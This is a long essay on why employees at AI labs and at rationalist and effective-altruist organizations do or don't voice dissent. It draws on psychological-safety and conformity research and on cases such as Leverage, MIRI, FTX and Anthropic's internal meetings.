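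If the grace period exists in labs too, a lab that doubles in a year has an unusually large share of its staff in that period, and a staff survey would make the culture look healthier than it is. Suppose newcomers average 5.6 on the safety scale and everyone else averages 5.2. With equal numbers of each, the lab scores 5.4. If growth then slows to 20% a year, newcomers make up only a sixth of the staff and the score falls to about 5.27, even though people with the same tenure feel as safe as before. Leaders might easily blame the drop on whatever they changed that year.

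Newcomers who feel safe may also have less to report. An evaluator in their fourth month might be willing to mention an odd test result but not recognize it as odd, or not know that it breaks a promise the company made two years earlier. The colleagues who would know are past the early period when people tend to feel safe, and in a company that is doubling in size they are a minority with many new people to train.

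### Team size

A company can grow without making its teams larger. A lab can keep its teams at seven people whether it employs 50 or 5,000. So the effect of team size on whether people speak up is separate from the effect of company growth, though people often cite one as evidence of the other.

LePine and Van Dyne (1998), in *Predicting voice behavior in work groups*, studied 441 employees in 95 work groups. They asked about people's self-esteem and satisfaction with the group, and recorded the group's size and whether it managed itself. Six months later, colleagues rated how much each person spoke up with constructive challenges. This design is stronger than most in the field because people did not rate themselves and the ratings came later.

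All these factors together explained 10% of the variation in voice. Group size can account for no more than that, so it is a weak predictor of whether someone will speak up. Size and management style mattered more for people with low self-esteem and for those who were satisfied with the group. Perhaps satisfied people speak up only when the setting makes it easy, while those with a serious grievance do so in any setting.

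The study's groups averaged fewer than five people, so we can't learn much from it about a launch review with forty people or a chat channel with a thousand. Those are the gatherings that get bigger as a lab grows.

### Distance from the leader

Leaders several levels up can discourage people they hardly know from speaking up. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) carried out 89 interviews in two manufacturing units and two research and development units of a high-tech multinational. They chose units whose staff had given very different answers to a company survey about speaking up. When interviewees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

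When people explained why they stayed silent with their immediate bosses, they cited futility about 1.8 times as often as fear, typically because they thought the boss lacked the power to fix the problem. With skip-level leaders, they cited fear more often than futility, and those who did think speaking up was pointless expected the leader not to be interested.

Skip-level leaders affect people through the policies they set and the stories that circulate about them, but Detert and Treviño found that they also have more direct contact with people far below them than one might think. This contact happens as they gather information, solve problems and hand out resources. If an executive snaps at an evaluator during a launch review, the evaluator's whole team may still be talking about it a month later, even if the executive forgot it by that evening.

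Much of the fear came from people deferring to authority almost automatically, rather than from anything a particular leader had done. In one extreme case, the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha passed up a chance to raise a concern eight days before the space shuttle Columbia burned up on reentry in 2003. As University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations* recounts, he later explained that he "just couldn't do it". He said he was "too low down" and the head of the mission management team was "way up here", holding a hand above his head. If people are reacting to the position itself, a chief executive has to do more than an ordinary manager to seem equally approachable.

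Plant directors in manufacturing and division leaders in research and development had the most influence on whether people spoke up, so the level that mattered most was not always the top. Detert and Treviño suggest that people watch whoever can settle the main uncertainties in their work. At an AI lab, that could be whoever sets launch dates or allocates computing power, and it may differ between teams. Training every manager to listen may therefore help less than changing how one or two people behave.

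The interviews' most awkward finding for a growing lab is that formal ways of speaking up, such as hotlines, open-door policies and scripted skip-level meetings, may make people feel less safe. A company that sets them up implicitly admits that speaking up is risky, and one interviewee wondered who paid the ombudsman's salary. This is a reason not to rely on such channels too heavily, but it doesn't show that a company would be better off without them, because the interviews can't show how people would have felt if the channels had not existed. The counts of fear and futility are limited too, because they only show what people at one company talked about, and people may not know what stops them from speaking up.

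Skip-level meetings, in which employees meet with their manager's boss, are the most popular remedy for distance between leaders and staff. *Being Bypassed*, an exploratory study of these meetings in US technology companies, describes them as widespread but inconsistent, with hardly any scholarly research on them. Its interviewees were the managers who are bypassed.

### Fear, futility and leaving it to others

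Suppose three evaluators each know about a failed test and say nothing. One is afraid of the reaction, another thinks nobody would do anything, and the third assumes a colleague has already reported it. Their manager sees the same silence from all three, but a remedy that works for one may not help the others.

In a 2003 interview study by Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin, employees most often said they kept concerns from a boss because they feared being labeled negatively and damaging relationships. This overlaps with the mum effect, but here people mainly worry about themselves. Often nobody has threatened them. In 2011, James Detert and Amy Edmondson described five unspoken rules that people follow without testing whether they apply. In Agility Visual's summary, one rule is to keep quiet about a problem unless you have solid data or a solution. Another is that whoever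 helped create a process will probably take offense if you suggest changing it. A third is that raising problems in front of your boss's superiors makes your boss look bad.

An evaluator who mentions one unexplained failure at a launch review could break all of these rules at once. The evaluator has no solution yet, the head of safeguards designed the filter, and the chief executive is in the room. The rules are mostly good manners, and people won't drop them just because a leader says in general terms that candor is welcome. Canceling a particular rule would probably help more, for example by telling evaluators to report a failure before they know its cause. People who have seen a colleague suffer for speaking up need something stronger, namely protection they can believe in.

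Protecting people who speak up does not help an evaluator who thinks reporting is pointless. That evaluator needs to reach someone with the authority to act, and then to hear what happened, including the reasons if the answer was no. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, argue that whether speaking up helps a unit depends on whom people speak to and whether the leader who hears them has the power to act. In a fast-growing company, many team leads are new and have little influence, so their staff may be right to think that telling them achieves nothing. Giving those leads the power to pause a test would do more for candor than training them to listen.

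The evidence on how much futility matters is mixed. In her study of the furniture company, Edmondson expected people to admit errors if they believed both that their team wouldn't reject them and that it could use the information. When members rated their own team's learning, confidence in the team's abilities didn't help predict it beyond psychological safety, but it did when outsiders rated the learning. Edmondson measured people's confidence in their own team, though, while Detert and Treviño's interviewees were talking about bosses who couldn't act and executives who wouldn't.

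The third evaluator is an example of the voice bystander effect. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found that when several people knew about an issue, each became less willing to raise it. They studied managers and employees in teams at a Fortune 500 company, then ran a laboratory experiment with students and a scenario study with American workers. The experiments had 163 students and 440 workers, according to Maryland Smith (2019), the University of Maryland's business school. In all three studies, the result held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference, which is good evidence that the effect isn't just due to fear or a sense of futility.

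A manager isn't necessarily worse informed as a result, because more people can speak up. Suppose the only person who knows about a problem would report it 80% of the time. If five people know and decide independently, the manager hears about it just as often when each has about a 28% chance of speaking up, since 1 − 0.72^5 is about 0.81. If each person's chance falls to 20%, the manager hears about it only 67% of the time. How far willingness drops at a lab is unknown, and people who sit together don't decide independently.

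More openness could make people more likely to stay silent. When a team posts a failed test in a channel with 200 members, each of them can reasonably suppose that someone closer to the launch has dealt with it. The obvious remedy is to name one person responsible for reporting each test, and to ask people individually what they have seen.

Good relationships with managers can reduce the fear of speaking up, but Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect is especially likely when colleagues have such relationships, because it is easy to believe that one of them will pass the problem on. A team may be unafraid of its head of safeguards and still not tell them about a failed test, since everyone assumes that someone else did.

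### Safe teams that don't disagree

Hardly any of this research follows an organization as it grows. To find out whether growth itself reduces candor, researchers would have to survey the same lab at 50, 500 and 5,000 people and compare staff of similar rank and tenure. The findings on rank and distance give reason to expect a decline in candor, though the finding on tenure suggests that rapid hiring could hide it for a while.

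A lab might hear little dissent even if all its teams felt safe. Edmondson's seven statements are about mistakes, asking for help, respect and taking risks. The one about problems and tough issues comes closest to disagreement, but none is about telling a leader that a plan is wrong. They also concern only the respondent's own team. Evaluators could trust one another, give their team the highest scores, and still agree that there is no point in taking their doubts about a launch to the chief executive.

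Psychological safety doesn't guarantee good results either. *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues, 2022) examined safety and felt accountability, or how far people feel answerable for their work, over time in 545 New York schools. Safety by itself was associated with a worse record of meeting targets. According to a summary of the paper, this means that safety works together with accountability and can't replace it. A school-wide average isn't the same as a belief that a team shares, and results from schools may not apply to labs. Still, evaluators could freely admit that they skipped a test and feel no pressure to run it.

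In *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety*, Edmondson and Kerrissey (2025) write that people mistake psychological safety for niceness, job security and getting one's way, among other things. On their account, a researcher could argue openly against training a new model, lose the argument, and have no reason to feel less safe. They also argue that a company can't create safety by adopting a policy.

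In 1999, Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesion, because people in a close-knit group can become less willing to challenge one another. Colleagues who are friends and joined the lab with the same view of AI risk might never punish objections because nobody raises any.

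## Pressure to agree in small rationalist and effective-altruist organizations

Many AI safety groups began as close teams of people who already agreed about AI risk, because they hired from two overlapping movements. The first, the rationalist community, formed in the late 2000s around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and the discussion site LessWrong. Yudkowsky also co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, one of the first organizations to study how to make advanced AI safe. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, ran workshops on reasoning. The second movement, effective altruism (EA), tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. It grew partly out of Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, and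 partly around GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose two founders had worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater.

For years, hardly anyone outside the rationalist and effective-altruist movements took the dangers of advanced AI seriously, so these movements supplied much of the field's staff and money. They still have links to the frontier labs. For example, Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 after co-founding GiveWell and helping lead Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), effective altruism's largest funder.

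Candor isn't guaranteed in a nonprofit of fifteen rationalists or effective altruists, even though it has almost none of the layers of management where a warning can get lost at a large lab, and its staff may well argue for fun. People from these circles have described losing friends over a critical paper, hiding behind a group pseudonym, and waiting four years to write about a former employer.

### Unanimous groups

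In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch sat a student among about seven others and asked each person in turn which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them in about 37% of those rounds, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. About a quarter of the students never gave in.

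Students followed the majority only about a quarter as often when they had one ally in the group who gave the right answer. An ally whose answers were worse than the majority's also made it easier to disagree. In one version the ally began agreeing with the majority partway through, and the students' errors jumped back to roughly the usual level. In another the ally left the room with an excuse, and errors rose less. A small organization may therefore suffer more when its one known skeptic publicly adopts the majority view than when that skeptic takes another job.

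Students who could write their answers privately also conformed much less, so many of those who went along aloud must have known the right answer. Asch's participants, however, were strangers judging lines, and the right answer was obvious. It is harder to tell whether a research plan will reduce AI risk, so someone who moves toward the views of respected colleagues may be learning from them. In 1996, Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 experiments of this type and found that conformity in the United States had fallen since the 1950s. Conformity was weaker when the majority came from a different group than the participant, but colleagues at work usually belong to the same group.

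In 1972 Irving Janis used "groupthink" to describe what happens when members of a close-knit group want unanimity so much that they stop weighing the alternatives. They censor their doubts, take silence for consent and pressure anyone who objects. The best-known example is the Kennedy administration's decision to back the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.

The theory of groupthink is much better known than its evidence warrants. Janis mostly studied decisions that had ended in disaster, so his cases can't show how often equally close groups decide well. In later experiments, cohesion did not reliably make decisions worse. In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared accounts of government decisions and found that faults in how groups were organized and ran their discussions predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion did not. Friendship among the staff of a safety nonprofit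 is therefore a poor warning sign. It is probably more worrying if the director always speaks first, or if nobody outside the group sees a plan before the group commits to it.

### Shared beliefs and borrowed opinions

Organizations have good reasons to hire people who share their mission. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense is unlikely to work hard at reducing it, and a team can't constantly argue about its basic premise. But if everyone already held the same views when they joined, their agreement is weak evidence that those views are right.

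Suppose *n* people each estimate how likely a research plan is to work. Their errors are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, 20 people are as accurate as about 3 independent ones, and 200 people are as accurate as about 3.3, because the result cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. A nonprofit that grows tenfold by hiring from the same circle may therefore gain very little independent judgment, even though it gains a lot of labor.

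Deference to a few respected thinkers makes people's opinions more correlated. It is often sensible, since a person who has worked on a question for ten years probably knows more about it than a new hire. It becomes a problem when people repeat a borrowed opinion as if it were their own, because a listener who hears five people agree doesn't realize that four of them got the idea from the fifth. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan (2025) interviewed ten people associated with troubled groups on the edge of the rationalist community, along with others who knew the community's early days. Brennan quotes the AI researcher Jessica Taylor as saying that rationalists "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

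Taylor recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that someone in the community told her that if she doubted that human-level AI was close, she must think she was better at reasoning about reasoning than Yudkowsky. Followers can evidently defer to a leader who doesn't want them to. Taylor later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject that way of arguing, and Brennan, a rationalist, describes him as someone who seeks out people who disagree.

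### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, a nonprofit led by Geoff Anders, studied psychology rather than AI, but it drew on the same community and also hoped to save the world. It is the extreme case of work overlapping with the rest of members' lives. According to the anonymous post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), perhaps half the members lived in the building where they worked. Staff had sessions with a "trainer" who both judged their performance and gave them something close to therapy. They also signed an agreement that prohibited publishing almost anything, and one person who started a personal blog on unrelated topics got a stern reprimand. The group's story was that no other organization had a plan that could possibly work.

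At Leverage, employees who disagreed with a boss could risk losing their home, friends and therapy as well as their job. Brennan found that many researchers got food, housing, friendship and romance through the organization, and that some felt helpless in the wider world after they left.

Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published a long first-hand account in October 2021. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Curzi wrote that Leverage "was very good at convincing me that I was wrong" and that it took years to regain self-trust. Curzi also described an unofficial agreement among departing members not to speak badly of the organization. People who have lost confidence in their own judgment talk themselves out of their concerns, so remedies for the fear of speaking up, or for the belief that it is futile, would not help them.

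Leverage's research groups also kept their work secret from one another, as well as from outsiders. Brennan points out that the groups that functioned well therefore couldn't act as a check on those that didn't. The saner groups, such as the one that started a cryptocurrency, tended to have a goal in the outside world. The groups that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds did worst.

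Other former members remember Leverage differently. Some thought its information rules were sensible and talked freely about work with partners and counselors outside it. The anonymous author knew people who felt severely harmed and others who found Leverage deeply worthwhile. Leverage later held its own inquiry and estimated that three to five of about 45 people had extremely negative experiences. But people with largely negative experiences declined to talk to its investigators, so that count is hard to trust. Other organizations that people distrust will also struggle to find out how widespread the distrust is.

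### MIRI and CFAR

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 but did not write about it until 2021. She had kept quiet largely out of fear, and found it easier to speak after Curzi did, much as the students in Asch's experiments found it easier to disagree with the group when they had an ally in the room.

In Taylor's account, the belief that human-level AI might arrive within 5 to 15 years made MIRI very secretive. Researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Under that rule, two researchers who privately doubted the same plan might never have learned that they agreed. Taylor was also discouraged from going ahead with a planned blog post about when human-level AI would be developed,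 on the grounds that discussing this openly would bring it sooner.

Some secrecy is justified. Nobody should publish a recipe for a pathogen, and a lab may have results that would help a careless competitor. Taylor complained that staff were also not allowed to discuss the secrecy rules themselves, so they couldn't say that the rules were too strict. An organization can keep dangerous technical details secret and still let people criticize its rules.

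Very high stakes can make doubt look like disloyalty, but they multiply the expected harm and benefit of criticism equally, so they give no reason to prefer silence. Suppose a researcher believes that their institute reduces the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8 million lives in expectation. If a critical blog post has a 1% chance of making the institute a tenth less effective, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and publishing it starts to feel monstrous. But if the post also has a 1% chance of correcting a mistake that is making the institute a tenth less effective, the expected gain is about 8,000 lives. People may still lean toward silence because damage to a reputation is easier to picture than a mistake that nobody has found yet.

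Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director, replied to the post. He believed that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it, but he felt misunderstood on several points. For example, he had offered a plan for averting disaster as a current best idea, and Taylor had presented it as something MIRI thought it must do. Soares also worried that people would stop airing grievances if a former employer argued with them, and he asked for better ways to handle this. However, an employer that never replies leaves errors uncorrected.

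Other staff rejected the comparison with Leverage. One said that people at CFAR criticized the organization far more often than they praised it. Much of MIRI's research was secret in 2019, but one of its researchers, Buck Shlegeris, still invited the public to ask him questions. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he promised to give personal views that nobody else at MIRI would check first.

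CFAR also held an event where current and former staff tried to name what had gone unspoken at the organization. In the comments on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, one organizer described the event as healing. A former curriculum director replied that they had been invited but declined, because they couldn't believe that they were welcome or that it would be safe to go. The people who speak at such an event are mainly those who already feel safe enough to attend.

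Taylor had linked MIRI and CFAR to several mental breakdowns, including her own. The most influential reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, who argued that nearly all the breakdowns involved a separate circle hostile to both organizations, though he admitted he didn't have hard evidence for every point. Taylor wrote in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) that her post's score on LessWrong then fell from above 200 to 61, while Alexander's comment reached 382. Readers may have been responding appropriately to relevant new information, but an employee deciding whether to write a similar post would still notice the drop.

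A single score also doesn't distinguish "this is wrong" from "this isn't worth reading." *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* describes LessWrong's test of separate votes for quality and agreement, which the site later adopted for comments. Readers can now upvote a well-argued objection and still mark that they disagree with it.

### A few large funders

A researcher who offends the only large funder in a field may have to leave it, whereas offending one of fifty possible funders does little harm. Some scholars of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, thought their field was close to having a single large funder. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that the field's approaches were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm.

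Cremer and Kemp's paper *Democratising Risk* went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, according to Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). They chose about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be skeptical. Many reviewers improved the arguments, but others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some people who agreed with it thanked them privately and asked not to be named.

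Cremer didn't know whether the fear of funders was warranted, and the funders' replies suggest that much of it wasn't. MacAskill said he was sorry about the trouble and offered to help pay for in-depth criticism of EA. One grantmaker wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. Another commenter said that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for Open Philanthropy. If these replies were sincere, scholars were suppressing criticism to please funders who had never asked them to. Employees similarly follow unspoken rules about what would offend a boss without testing whether those rules are right.

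A promise of this kind offers limited reassurance, because rejected applicants never learn whether their criticism affected the decision. One commenter thought the paper was poorly argued and said that funders are entitled to stop paying for consistently bad arguments. But the commenter admitted that people who hold the prevailing view find it hard to tell a wrong criticism from one that merely contradicts that view. Workers in Prendergast's model of "yes men" face the same problem with their managers.

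In January 2023 about ten people published *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of effective altruism's reasoning, governance and distribution of power. Each had reached most of the criticisms independently before learning that others shared them. They published anonymously through a group account, ConcernedEAs, and said they would probably stay anonymous until the movement sent "costly signals" that deep public criticism would not harm someone's career, funding or social life. They called funders' assurances admirable but evidently did not find them sufficient.

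A commenter asked the anonymous critics for one concrete example of a good "deep" critique that the movement had failed to consider properly. They named *Democratising Risk* and their own post, and argued that a chilling effect, in which people keep quiet for fear of consequences that others have suffered, naturally leaves few examples. That is true, but it also makes their claim hard to test. Both critiques appeared in public and drew hundreds of comments and votes, so the fear did not silence everyone. But because of it, *Democratising Risk* took up a great deal of its authors' time, and the critics withheld their names from their post.

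### The warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

In all these cases, people hesitated to speak. At Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, people spoke up early and took their concerns straight to the movement's leaders, but this had little effect.

Sam Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, started Alameda in 2017 to earn money for EA causes, with EA staff and investors. In early April 2018, four executives confronted Bankman-Fried. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) reported that in their planning document they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers, and failing to tell investors about poor performance. They offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. He refused, and the management team and roughly half of the 30 employees resigned.

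Around this time Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Karnofsky and the philosopher Nick Beckstead about Bankman-Fried's honesty, according to four people who knew of the conversations. How the three reacted is less clear. People familiar with the discussions told TIME that leaders played the concerns down as typical startup squabbles or "he said-she said." One person wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed them as "rumor." Semafor, citing a person with knowledge of the discussions, reported in *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* that trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose board included Bankman-Fried, considered allegations of unethical business practices that year and took no action.

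Bankman-Fried left that board in 2019 and founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2022 its charitable fund, which Beckstead ran, gave more than $160 million to EA causes, including about $33 million to organizations connected to MacAskill. FTX collapsed that November, with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The leaders' failure was less simple than it looks in hindsight. Nobody who warned them in 2018 alleged a specific crime or foresaw the fraud, which prosecutors date from 2019. Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at the Centre. The people who complained were also describing the same quarrel, so their accounts were not independent. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an investigation by a law firm. Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent charity,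 later said the investigation had found no evidence that its people knew of the fraud. That finding does not settle whether the leaders handled the 2018 warnings well.

However, they had better evidence than people's word, because half of Alameda's staff had given up their jobs. That is harder to dismiss than a complaint, which may be cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's sense. The departures didn't prove fraud, but they were a good reason to ask for Alameda's accounts and to hesitate before vouching for its chief executive. Instead, MacAskill wrote "Very much so!" when he vouched for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk in 2022.

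Bankman-Fried's money may have affected how leaders listened to concerns as well as who raised them. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. An early employee who saw Bankman-Fried's conduct and stayed silent said his standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking up, particularly if they hoped to work at EA organizations later. A person who warned others recalled Bankman-Fried saying that MacAskill and Karnofsky would believe him instead.

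### Criticism that won prizes and criticism that changed decisions

Few movements publish as much criticism of themselves as rationalism and effective altruism. All of the critiques of MIRI, CFAR and EA quoted here appeared on the communities' own forums or were discussed there at length, and senior people answered several of them. In 2022 EA organizers ran a contest for criticism and red teaming (searching for the flaws in an idea), which attracted more than 300 entries and paid out roughly $120,000. Both top prizes went to detailed technical work, one examining GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and the other a forecast of AI progress by an Open Philanthropy researcher.

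Some criticism of this kind has changed decisions. Also in 2022, researchers at the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that GiveWell's analysis of deworming programs assumed the benefits to a child's later income never fade. GiveWell accepted the point, lowered its estimate, and said it would have recommended several million dollars less for deworming if it had corrected the analysis earlier. It paid the critics and then started its own contest for criticism.

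Criticism of how the movement distributes power has had less visible effect. Cremer proposed reforms including whistleblower protection and less dependence on EA funders. By Cremer's account, a meeting with MacAskill and an email with more concrete steps led to no follow-up. After FTX collapsed, the post *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows?* expressed surprise at how little people had publicly discussed adopting these proposals, many of which its author thought were obviously worth doing.

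The movement did respond to some extent. A week after *Doing EA Better*, its follow-up, *Preamble to the Preamble* (2023), reported that very prominent members had written to the authors and were willing to discuss concrete actions. Later that year, *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, 2023) summarized a review of possible reforms, carried out by people from the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy and a research institute, with input from about a dozen others. These responses went beyond praise, but reviewing possible reforms is still some way short of making them.

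Leaders who welcome factual corrections but reject criticism of their strategy are not necessarily hypocrites. Fixing a mistake in a spreadsheet threatens nobody's position, while whether a few donors should decide what a field studies is a strategic question, and leaders may sincerely reject the case for change. But because the change would reduce their own influence, their rejection is weaker evidence that the proposal was bad. Prizes for criticism are a poor test of candor for the same reason. They show which criticism the judges admired, and critics who want to win have an incentive to choose targets the judges don't mind seeing criticized.

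More recent evidence is scarce. Brennan's interviewees in 2025 spoke candidly, partly because they included friends and former partners, but they were describing groups that had gone badly wrong. Staff at the newer safety nonprofits have written little in public about dissent inside them. In a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, about three in ten respondents said they had lost substantial trust in EA's leaders because of the FTX crisis. If Roberts and O'Reilly's findings about trust in superiors apply here, those leaders should expect to hear less bad news than before.

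In an entry to the 2022 contest, a writer using the pseudonym Sven Rone argued that EA had a conflict of interest over cryptocurrency because it depended on Bankman-Fried's money. The essay came out about two months before FTX collapsed, and EA organizations kept accepting his money until it ran out.

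## Stated norms, all-hands meetings and open written debate

The easiest way for leaders to encourage candor is to say that they want it, and most AI safety organizations do. In its published values, Anthropic calls itself a "high-trust, low-ego organization" whose people communicate "kindly and directly" and assume good intentions even when they disagree. Apollo Research's job advertisements describe a culture of truth-seeking and constructive feedback. Coefficient Giving listed openness among its operating values when it was called Open Philanthropy.

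OpenAI's list of values from October 2023 included "intense and scrappy" and "team spirit", but nothing about disagreement. When current and former employees of AI companies asked in June 2024 for more freedom to criticize their employers, OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial".

In all of this, the labs praise openness but promise nothing to a person who disagrees. A real right to disagree would specify who has to listen, whether they have to answer, and what they may not do to the person who objected. The labs make firmer promises in their policies on reporting breaches and safety concerns, but those are little use to someone who simply thinks the strategy is wrong.

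Staff at the UK AI Security Institute have something closer to a right, because they are civil servants. The Civil Service Code forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts when they give advice. If they believe someone is asking them to break the code, their department must consider the concern and make sure they don't suffer for raising it. They can also take it to an independent commission. But the code also forbids them to frustrate a policy once ministers have decided on it. An evaluator at the institute therefore has a duty to report a bad test result and some protection if a superior wants to hide it, but no right to keep resisting a lawful decision that seems unwise.

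Even a vague norm can help a nervous evaluator, who can open with "the company asks us to be direct" to make the objection look less like a personal attack. But if the same norm also asks people to be kind and assume good intentions, it can make some concerns harder to raise. Someone who thinks the company has knowingly broken a safety commitment can't easily say so while assuming good intentions, and a manager who dislikes the message can complain that it wasn't kind.

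### Anthropic's talks and Slack posts

New employees learn more from what leaders do than from a values page. Near the end of Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he probably spends a third of his time, maybe 40%, making sure Anthropic's culture is good. At 2,500 people, he could no longer do that person by person, so he wrote or spoke to the whole company.

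Every two weeks Amodei holds an hour-long company meeting, which staff named the Dario Vision Quest. He works from a document of three or four pages and covers three or four topics, such as the models in development, the products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics. He says what he and the other leaders think, then answers questions. A large fraction of the company attends, in person or online.

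Between talks, he writes in his own Slack channel. Many posts respond to questions, things he has noticed at the company, or worries raised in internal surveys. Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* adds that his long posts often draw equally long replies, and that these exchanges form an archive of the company's internal debates.

Amodei says he wants a reputation for telling the company the truth, including about its problems, without what he calls "corpo speak". He thinks defensive language is often necessary in public, where many people interpret things in bad faith. But he told Patel that inside a company of people you trust, "you can really just be entirely unfiltered."

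He contrasted this direct connection with "passing things down the chain six levels deep". Taken literally, this implies fewer than four reports per manager at 2,500 people, so it may just be a figure of speech. The talk mainly addresses instructions and explanations that get garbled on the way down, whereas news of a failed test has to travel up.

### What frankness at the top can and can't do

When a leader admits a mistake in front of everyone, staff learn that mentioning mistakes is allowed. This matters most to the many recent hires at a fast-growing company. A searchable archive also helps them, because someone who joined last month can look up how Amodei responded to a blunt reply a year ago.

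Frankness is also more believable when it is risky. A chief executive who tells thousands of people something embarrassing is trusting them not to repeat it, a risk that bland reassurance doesn't carry. This shows that the leader is willing to speak plainly, but not that they welcome disagreement, since many blunt people hate being contradicted.

Regular talks by a chief executive can encourage staff to echo the views they hear, a drawback Amodei did not mention. Subordinates in Prendergast's model of "yes men" have to guess what the boss believes, but Anthropic's staff can find out at a talk every two weeks. If the chief executive says that a new safeguard looks solid, an evaluator writing up an ambiguous test the next day knows which conclusion will seem sensible. Leaders can reduce this effect by collecting written estimates from staff before giving their own.

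Some shared views at Anthropic seem to have hardened. The Washington Post, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), concluded from interviews that Amodei's essays, memos and talks had established a set of beliefs that people at the company treat as obvious. These include the beliefs that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States needs to limit China's AI development. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the talks, because people who already held these views were more likely to apply and to be hired.

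Open argument also favors people who argue well. Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in late 2022, when about forty people shared the office, and in theory it was an excellent place to disagree. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls brilliant colleagues and a leadership that was "very responsive to criticism". After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained on Slack the next day that it set the wrong tone and that rice and beans would have been better.

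Yet within weeks Vendrov doubted that the company's alignment research would work on more powerful models. He suppressed those doubts, telling himself that he was too fond of grand theories. By December he felt that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments, so he resolved to develop better ones. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager suggested working more hours to fit in both kinds.

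Vendrov stresses that this is one junior employee's memory of a short period, weighted toward emotional moments. He may also have lost the arguments because he was wrong. Still, he kept quiet about those doubts because he treated losing an argument as a reason to distrust his own judgment. Fear and a long chain of command play almost no part in his account. A leader who wants to hear from someone like that can ask for a prediction instead of a debate, such as what result in six months would show that the research plan is failing. They can check the prediction later, regardless of who argued better.

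### A question in front of thousands

If half an hour of each talk goes to questions and each question takes three minutes, there is time for ten questions per talk, or 260 a year. That is six or seven a year for each person in a company of forty, but only one about every twenty years for each person at Anthropic's size in September 2026.

Somebody has to choose which questions leaders answer at an all-hands meeting. At Google, staff for years submitted questions through an internal tool and voted on which ones the leaders should answer. Voting works well for concerns that many people share, such as pay, layoffs or a controversial contract, but badly for problems that few people know about. If only an evaluator's team of seven knows about a failed test, a question about it might get seven votes while one about office space gets four hundred, because almost nobody else can tell whether the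 test is important.

The evaluator also has good reasons not to submit it. The head of safeguards may not have heard about the test yet, and would then learn of it in front of the whole company. If the evaluator has misread the data, thousands of colleagues will see the mistake. The chief executive will have no time to look into the matter and can say little more than that someone will follow up.

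Public questions do have the advantage that everyone hears them. If one researcher asks why the company is training a larger model before its monitoring works, others who wondered the same thing learn that they have an ally, as some students in Asch's experiments did. A good answer also reaches all of them.

A more private message can carry urgent bad news faster. In mid-February 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, Amodei received a Slack message saying that senior members of the safety team were worried about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release. They feared that without the right safeguards, people could use it to help create bioweapons. This is very close to the example of the evaluator and the launch, and here the warning did reach the person who could stop the release. But the worried employees were senior, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen to a doubt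 held only by someone four levels down.

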